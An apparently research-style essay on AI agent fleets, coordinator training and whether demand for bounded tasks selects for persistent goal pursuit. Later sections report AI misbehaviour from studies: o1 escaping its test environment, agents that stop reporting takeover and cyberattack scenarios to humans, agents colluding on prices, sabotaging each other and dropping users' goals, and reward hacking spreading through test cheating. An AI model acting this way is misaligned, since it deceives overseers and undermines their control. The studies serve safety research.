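Many users pay a flat monthly fee instead of these prices, so an extra worker costs them nothing until they reach a limit. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic is putting a limit on a Claude AI feature* reports that Anthropic introduced weekly limits because some people were running Claude Code around the clock. According to Tessl, subscribers paying $200 a month could expect 240 to 480 hours of Claude Sonnet 4 a week. A week has 168 hours, so reaching that limit required running more than one session at once. Anthropic expected its limits, including lower ones for cheaper plans and larger models, to affect fewer than 5% of users, so very heavy use was rare at the time, even though subscribers paid nothing extra for it.

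Flat fees have since come under more strain. In May 2026, Anthropic moved third-party agent tools such as OpenClaw to a separate monthly credit, and Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) expresses doubt that all-you-can-eat subscriptions will survive. Anthropic warns that Projects use up a plan's allowance faster than a single session does. It remains unclear how many subscribers would still choose a fleet if they paid for every token, and their present behaviour doesn't show this.

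### Who reads it all?

Willison's first objection to parallel agents was that he had to review their code, and he could barely keep up with one agent. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of his iPhone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. At that rate, a feature every 80 minutes, agents that never stopped would build 18 a day. Someone who spends 20 minutes reviewing each feature and has four hours a day for reviewing can get through 12, so even agents working one at a time would outpace the reviewer, and a parallel fleet would add to the backlog.

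Blahunka used a manager session that started a new, short-lived agent for each feature, and nothing ran in parallel except two reviewers. The model was working only 26% of the time, with the rest spent on tasks such as tests, builds and checks in a phone simulator. A model that answered instantly would therefore have shortened the overnight run by about a quarter at most, and parallel agents would have needed their own simulators. After he made a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features.

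When people are present, agents wait for them instead. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from the Anthropic study that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. At that rate, an agent five times as fast would shorten a session by only 16%. Parallel work is supposed to fill this waiting time, but it also causes some of it, because someone who divides their attention evenly between five sessions leaves each of them waiting most of the time. The figure therefore doesn't mean that staff are slow to respond.

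The same study found that employees responded by spending more of their interactive sessions on "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to follow what they do. The share rose from 10% to 22%. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so they presumably don't read it all. Users can also lose track of where their work is. In February 2026, Willison lost a whole feature because he couldn't remember which branch, folder or cloud machine it was in. It had been in a temporary folder that a crash erased, and Claude Code recovered it from old session logs.

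People who run large fleets get around the limit by giving most of the review to other agents. Holloran's workers must send their code to a separate agent that sees only the changes, and keep fixing it until that agent has no more objections. He hears about a pull request only after it passes all the automatic checks, and then reads the list of objections the worker skipped. In one November run, his fleet opened 36 pull requests, and he merged 33 of them within a few hours. If he took three hours, he spent an average of five or six minutes on each.

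Groth merged 662 pull requests for one app in five days and 478 for another over two weeks. Spending five minutes on each of the 662 would have taken him 11 hours a day. A fresh agent reviews each change, and he mainly handles questions from his orchestrators, but he still calls himself the bottleneck. His number of commits also rose faster than the amount of work, because he used to work for a day or more before committing anything.

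### Agents that stay

Some demand is instead for an agent that a person can rely on for months. Bronsdon (2026), in *The Infrastructure Behind Agents That Run for Months*, interviews Tony Holdstock-Brown, who uses "long-running agent" for an agent that stays in service for months and accumulates its own context. His company, Inngest, sells infrastructure for such agents and sponsors the podcast. The people who ran Claude Code around the clock may also have wanted one agent to work on one goal for days, though a loop of fresh sessions would have used up their allowance in the same way.

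Persistent assistants, which watch an inbox or a project and act without being asked, are the clearest product of this kind. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announced in July that its assistant Cowork could run scheduled tasks even when all the user's devices were offline.

Such an assistant is idle most of the time. Anthropic explains that events such as a message or a timer first go into an inbox, because two events that reached the agent directly could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. A background program takes an event from the inbox and starts a session. The agent does the work, saves what the next run will need and stops. It uses no tokens between runs. Its owner sees one assistant with a long memory, but it works in a series of short runs connected by stored notes. Holdstock-Brown's agents also have something in common with a fleet, since running one involves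 managing subagents for every customer.

People who buy persistent assistants want continuity, and sellers have found that they can provide much of it with stored notes, without keeping one context going. It is harder to tell whether such notes are enough for a difficult project than whether they are enough for email.

### Preferences and limits

Users' accounts agree most that they dislike watching an agent think, explaining the same project twice and carrying messages between agents. Groth used to copy bug reports from one thread into another by hand, and now talks mainly to his orchestrators. Fleets with a coordinator avoid these problems, but so would a single agent that was fast enough and remembered everything. The wish to run several unrelated jobs at once seems likely to last longer, because people would still want more than one thing done at a time even with a better model.

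Other habits probably reflect what models can't yet do. People give workers small pieces partly because contexts fill up and long runs go wrong, and they add independent reviewers because agents approve their own code too readily. These habits can change quickly. While Groth ran his orchestrator in Codex, his main app got 65 to 92 commits a week. In the first full week after he moved the same setup to Claude Opus 5.5, it got 1,516. He credits the model, although he was also refining the system and had reason to be excited about it.

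Session records could show whether users prefer fleets or need them, if the records included which sessions served the same goal, how long each agent lasted, and whether a person or the model decided to start more. The most informative records would come from just after the release of a model that is better at long tasks, with prices and limits unchanged. If users then gave one agent bigger jobs, they had used fleets largely to work around the old model's weaknesses. If they kept dividing jobs that one agent could now finish, they must value something else about fleets, such as speed or separate contexts.

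A company could also test directly whether customers will pay more for speed. It could give randomly chosen customers two offers for the same project at the same price per token, one using a single agent and the other a fleet, and tell them only the expected cost and finishing time of each. Customers who chose the cheaper offer despite its later finish would be showing that they didn't need a fleet for that job.

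## Which abilities each arrangement rewards

Customers who buy finished projects also influence which agents developers build next. If customers don't care how long each agent runs, developers will build whatever abilities get projects finished.

### The selection argument

A fleet can assemble many projects from pieces that are each checked by a test or another agent. Developers who want their models to do well in fleets will therefore train them for local competence, the ability to finish checkable pieces. If this is right, demand for year-long projects could grow enormously without favouring agents that can pursue one aim for a year.

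Some of this selection happens during reinforcement learning, which favours whatever earned a high reward. The rest happens when fleet operators compare finished models and keep the one that completes the most pieces that pass the checks per dollar. Suppose two models translate files from Zig to Rust equally well, but one would also stay committed to the port for a month. In a fleet that ends each worker after one file, that commitment has no benefit, and it could do harm if the worker starts improving files that belong to other workers.

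The argument shows only that nobody has to select workers for sustained goal pursuit. The workers could still acquire it as a by-product of training for something else.

### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) made an early version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or designing a spacecraft. Some services would coordinate others, and some would develop new ones. Much of the writing on AI risk at the time instead pictured a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Drexler argued that people value AI for what it does for them, and that a self-improving general agent would add nothing they couldn't get from the services.

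Drexler's case depends on the difference between bounded and open-ended goals. An agent with almost any open-ended goal has reason to protect itself and acquire resources, because both will help it later. A system that has to deliver a translation by noon gains nothing from securing its own future, however intelligent it is. He expected stronger optimisation to narrow a system's focus further, until its components "have no spare time to daydream about world domination".

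He also argued that a system of rational agents need not maximise any utility function, even if each agent maximises its own.

Drexler didn't think this made AI safe. He saw no sharp line between safe services and dangerous agents, and thought people would probably build the agents unless something stopped them. He also warned that interactions among services could produce agent-like behaviour that nobody designed, and called for more research on how to avoid it.

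### Replies to the services model

The best-known case for the other side is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which is a little older than Drexler's report. Branwen argues that "agent AIs", which act for themselves and learn how to learn, will be more intelligent, efficient and valuable than "tool AIs", which only compute answers for people to act on.

That is a strong argument against AI that only gives advice, and the market for coding agents has confirmed it. It is weaker against the selection argument, because a worker that runs commands, reads the errors and tries again is already an agent in Gwern's sense, even if it lasts only an hour. Drexler's services include such agents.

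*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a more relevant objection, that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. The model was working on a single bounded task, so the example suggests that training for local competence can produce determination, but it doesn't show that the determination would last beyond the task.

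Another reply is that AI has not developed the way Drexler imagined. In *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, his Alignment Forum summary of Drexler's report, Shah says the report's core idea is to look at the path by which people will develop general intelligence. Drexler imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one general model now writes code, translates and plans, and becomes a specialist when someone gives it the right instructions. That makes it much easier to turn a service provider into a general agent than Drexler expected.

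Commenters have also pointed out that some buyers want open-ended results rather than a finished project. A person might want an agent to make as much money as possible with little supervision, a goal with no natural end. The selection argument covers demand for long projects but not this open-ended demand, even if a fleet of short-lived workers would do most of the work in either case.

### Does the coordinator need a long view?

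Even if workers need to be good only at their own tasks, some person or agent has to remember the project's purpose and notice when the pieces no longer serve it. In the projects described earlier, people did much of this, with the help of written plans and tests. As agents take over the planning, demand for long projects could start to select for coordinators that pursue goals over long periods.

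A fleet may have only a few planners, as in Cursor's browser project. But a planner that divides its part of the work badly can waste the work of a dozen workers, so an operator should be willing to pay a lot for a slightly better planner.

A coordinator needs judgment as well as endurance. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many workers different models ran at once, and how much faster the job finished than if the same work had run in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The time saved depended on how well the coordinator avoided needless waiting and repeated work, which takes judgment even on a job that lasts only ten minutes.

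### From written roles to trained teams

In August 2025, most fleets relied on instructions written by hand. Anthropic's research system had fixed roles for searching and for adding citations, and its prompt specified how many workers to start. In Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain predicted that this approach would fade. They compared it to telling a model to "think step by step", which became unnecessary once training had improved the models. They expected AI companies to train models to decide how many agents to start, how to divide a task and how to resolve conflicts, and thought major announcements could come within a year or two.

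They expected cost to be a limit, along with the share of tasks that can be split without much shared context, but they thought most economically relevant tasks could be split this way. The forecast about training held up well, as Moonshot published its method for training a coordinator less than six months later.

The May 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* described Kimi as the only industrial system it covered whose developers had disclosed such training. Since then, Zarov and colleagues have published their own method with Avalon-M1, and they report that DeepSeek gives its V4.1-Flash model a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for slowness.

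### Kimi: train the coordinator, freeze the workers

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how Moonshot trained only the coordinator. The workers ran on fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treated their reports like any other information the coordinator received.

The developers gave two reasons for freezing the workers. Whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each worker did, so it is hard to know which behaviour to reward. Training can also become unstable if the workers change while the coordinator is learning to manage them.

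The reward for a run was

λ₁ × (bonus for starting workers) + λ₂ × (share of workers' tasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

Without the bonus for starting workers, the coordinator tended to end up doing everything itself. But that bonus can lead the coordinator to start many workers needlessly, so the reward also counted finished tasks. The developers phased out both bonuses during training by reducing λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end the reward depended only on the result.

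They also limited the time a run could take, measured in "critical steps". At each stage, this measure adds the coordinator's own steps to those of the slowest worker:

critical steps = Σ (coordinator's steps + slowest worker's steps)

Suppose the coordinator spends one step starting three workers, which take 10, 12 and 40 steps. The stage counts as 41 critical steps, the coordinator's one plus the slowest worker's 40. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 20 steps reduces the count to 21, but adding five more workers with ten steps each doesn't change it. The coordinator therefore benefits from finding the longest job and splitting it.

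The training tasks included searches across many independent sources, analysis of long documents and large batches of downloads. The model was never instructed to work in parallel, but a single agent would have struggled to finish within the limits. The speedup Moonshot advertises comes from broad searches, where a combined measure of completeness and accuracy also rose, from 72.8% for one agent to 79.0% for the trained system.

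This reward favours coordinators that divide a job well and finish it quickly. Nothing in it favours those that keep caring about the job after delivering the result, or that can hold an aim for weeks. The most openly documented example of coordinator training is therefore weak evidence that coordinators are becoming more persistent.

### Avalon-M1: one reward for the whole team

In Avalon-M1, every agent learns. A team's reward is the total its agents earn before a deadline. Zarov and colleagues ran 16 attempts at each task and compared the totals. If a team did better than the others in its group, training made everything its agents had written more likely, including the contributions of an agent that had held the team back.

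This method gives each agent a noisy signal. Suppose, for example, that nine agents make independent contributions that vary equally, and the team's reward is their sum. The correlation between one agent's contribution and the reward is then 1/√9, or one third. Training on the team's reward would need roughly nine times as many runs to learn as much about that agent's behaviour as training on a reward for that agent alone. Zarov and colleagues used large batches of runs to deal with the noise, but doubt that this alone would be enough for teams of hundreds.

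| | Kimi K2.5 | Avalon-M1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns | The coordinator | Every agent |
| Workers | Fixed copies of earlier versions | The same model as the coordinator |
| What counts | The final result, plus bonuses that fade out | The total reward the team earns |
| Pressure to be quick | A limit on critical steps | A deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five |

Unlike Kimi's workers, Avalon-M1's learn from the success of the project, and most of them stay until the team has finished. A worker can therefore be rewarded for something it does in the first hour because of what that makes possible in the fifth. This could favour workers that pursue a long-term aim, but it could also favour workers that follow a useful routine without one.

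### One model in two roles

Avalon-M1's agents all share one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The coordinator and its specialists differ only in their instructions and the information they have received. Zarov and colleagues compare the weights to a gene pool, because any behaviour that succeeds in one role becomes more likely in the model that plays all of them. If training made coordinators better at holding a goal for a long time, a specialist with a ten-minute task might develop the same tendency.

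Freezing the workers prevents this only during training. If an operator later uses the finished Kimi model for the workers too, the workers will have whatever the coordinator learned. This weakens the selection argument considerably, because many fleets use one model for both roles.

Using cheaper models as workers can lower a fleet's cost, since workers write most of its tokens, and cheaper models did the job well in Cursor's SQLite experiment. If separate worker models become standard, developers could train them almost entirely on bounded tasks. A leading model would probably still have to both plan and do the workers' tasks, since customers also use it without a fleet.

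### How Avalon-M1's teams changed

Early in training, all the specialists usually reported directly to the coordinator. As training went on, the coordinator began to hire a "lead engineer". In the 15 training environments where teams built software, lead roles rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. On EdgeBench, which the model hadn't trained on, they rose from about 2% to 8%.

A lead was mostly a builder. It made twice as many calls to the tools that do the work as other specialists did, and only 6.5% of its calls were for coordination, compared with 31% of theirs. The coordinator checked the lead's record of its work 25 times as often as that of any other specialist. The lead, rather than the coordinator, therefore had the fullest picture of the code.

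Teams also changed how they divided software projects during training. The share of opening plans that gave different components to different agents fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent built the code and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. The second approach is close to Yan's recommendation that only one agent should write the code, and nobody programmed Avalon-M1 to use it. The share of team runs with at least one peer review also rose, from 40% to 67%.

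These changes suggest that a reward for the whole team can favour one worker that keeps most of the context. They don't show that the reward made that worker better at pursuing a goal, because specialists in Avalon-M1 last for the whole task by design. Zarov and colleagues also penalised teams for hiring too few specialists, and some of the same habits might have appeared with a different reward.

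### Can a group have a goal that no member has?

Training a team of agents on its total score could in principle produce a group that pursues the score relentlessly, even though each member thinks only about its own job. For example, one agent might build, another test, and a third report what is still failing. If these routines help teams score well, training reinforces them.

Avalon-M1's behaviour in simple games suggests that the shared reward didn't make its members devoted to groups in general. In one game, each player could contribute to a fund that benefited everyone. Average contributions reached 81% halfway through training, fell to 31%, and later recovered to about half, except when players could punish each other for giving too little. In another game, six of eight players had to cooperate to win the larger prize. The share who tried fell from 98% to 56% as more agents chose the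 safe option because they couldn't count on the others.

Zarov and colleagues also tested the agents in three scenarios where they should have refused to do something harmful and told a human about it.

| Scenario | Refusal | Reporting early in training | Reporting later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a human committee | No agent took control in 300 runs | Every run | At most 7% of runs |
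| Signing a falsified safety report | At least 99% of agents refused | 68% of agents | 36–38% at the lowest point, 53% at the end |
| Joining a cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 0% of runs at the end |

The agents nearly always recognised that something was wrong, but in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios they stopped telling anyone outside the group. Zarov and colleagues suggest that this happened because training never rewarded outside reporting, though their experiments can't confirm it. They also can't show that the shared reward was responsible, because they didn't compare the agents with a model trained alone.

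This pattern complicates Drexler's view that optimisation makes systems safer by narrowing their focus. An agent that attends only to its task has little reason to seize control, and none of the 2,400 agents in the takeover scenario did. But it also has little reason to write to an inspector, a safeguard that people would want it to keep. None of this is evidence that any agent had acquired a longer-term goal.

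### When every worker is a copy

A group can also be persistent simply because copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so a replacement will often do what its predecessor would have done. Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to build its own impressive project, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

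This can be useful for a fleet because it gives short-lived workers some consistent habits without shared memory, but it doesn't guarantee that their choices will make sense together. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that shared a limited queue for computing jobs all tried to get ahead by checking it constantly, and together they defeated that purpose. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

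Copies can also produce a group result that nobody asked for. Anthropic told groups of three to eight agents to sell the same product, with each agent maximizing its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The instructions never mentioned forming a cartel, but each seller had its own reason to keep prices up, so the group's goal wasn't entirely separate from its members' goals.

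### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic also tested agents that persist in conflicting goals. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other, and watched for four hours. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own.

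How the conflicts ended depended on the model. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of the Claude Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had already shut the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. In some runs, all but one of the agents gave up.

These were bounded jobs of the kind a fleet gives its workers, yet the agents still protected their work and fought over access to the machine. A bounded task can give an agent a reason to remove an obstacle before the task ends, even though Drexler is right that it gives the agent no reason to secure its long-term future. Giving each worker a goal that expires therefore doesn't by itself prevent this kind of conflict in a fleet.

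The group had no consistent direction until some agents compromised by giving up their own goals. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed on a performance contest, and the losers conceded and abandoned what their users had asked for.

### What a fresh start removes

The selection argument depends on checks that reward good work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School shows how checks can fail to do this, and how much of a bad habit survives when a new agent takes over. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code could not pass. The agents were told not to use special tricks to get past the test, and to report any task they couldn't complete.

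When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a record of their teammates' work, 94% cheated if it included a cheat marked as accepted, and 4% cheated if it contained only honest work. Having another agent review the code only partly prevented cheating. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers who saw them in the record went on to cheat.

Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record:

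| Who solved the second problem | Cheated after seeing an accepted cheat earlier | Cheated after seeing an empty record |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, in the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| A new agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

In the first row, a single agent's habit persisted through its context. Replacing the agent removed most of the effect. The remaining seven points could be chance, given 168 agents in each condition. Starting fresh loses useful context, as Yan complains, but it can also remove bad precedents.

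A group of agents can keep a bad habit going even if no member would do so alone. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and the share of others who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. The habit persisted through the code agents could see, and when the networks moved on to a new problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

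The results also depended heavily on the model. Most of these figures come from one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. A developer that trains or chooses workers only by their results on visible tests could end up selecting for cheating.

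### When a piece takes a month

A worker's task can be bounded and still be long. In the reliability model used earlier, the best task size for an agent with a 40-hour horizon was about 18 hours of human work. If the horizon grows tenfold in a year, as recent trends suggest, the best size grows to about 180 hours, more than a month of full-time work.

Better handoffs would favor smaller pieces, but far too little to cancel this effect. If each handoff lost 1% instead of the 3% assumed earlier, the best piece length would fall to about 0.29 of the horizon. For a 400-hour horizon, that is about 116 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

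To finish a task that would take a person a month, an agent has to recover from failed approaches, keep to earlier decisions and notice when it has drifted. Doing a task of that length well is almost the same as pursuing a goal over a long period. So as agents become able to complete longer tasks, demand for bounded work could select for agents that pursue goals persistently, even if every fleet divides its work perfectly and every worker stops when it has finished.

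Drexler distinguishes an agent that works steadily toward a delivery and then stops from one that looks for ways to keep going, and that distinction still matters here. A month-long piece of work might also keep an agent busy for only a day or two. But workers will probably need more skills than an afternoon's task requires quite soon.

### What would count as evidence?

To show that selection favours coherence, researchers would have to observe a change, for example by comparing a model before and after training and checking whether its more coherent attempts had earned higher rewards. They would also have to measure coherence separately from persistence.

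One way to measure coherence is to look at repeated trade-offs. Suppose a project's modules can all run faster if they use more memory. Researchers could record how much extra memory each agent will use to save a millisecond, and check whether a single ratio of memory to time explains the choices. They could do the same for the coordinator's instructions and for the finished product. Replacing different parts of the system would then help show where any consistency comes from.

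| Where selection favours coherence | What researchers would see as training progresses |
|---|---|
| The worker | Workers make more consistent trade-offs even outside the fleet, with no coordinator or rulebook |
| The coordinator | The product's trade-offs change when researchers replace the coordinator, but not when they replace the workers |
| The whole system | The product becomes more consistent than any agent is alone, and stays so when researchers replace any one member |

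A shared rulebook could produce the same result as a coherent system, so researchers would need to remove or change it in some runs. Copies of one model would also agree with each other for reasons unrelated to the team, so some fleets should mix models.

To test how each arrangement affects persistence, researchers could train the same starting model in four ways: alone on long projects, only as a worker on short pieces, only as a coordinator, and as every member of a team with a shared reward. Each trained model would then work alone on an unfamiliar long project where the obvious approach is blocked. Halfway through, the user would cancel part of the job. A usefully persistent agent would find another approach and drop the cancelled part.

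If only the models trained on long projects or as coordinators did well, a fleet operator could get long projects done without making its workers persistent. If the model trained on short pieces did just as well, training a model to do short pieces well would also be producing sustained goal pursuit, and assigning work in short pieces would not prevent it.
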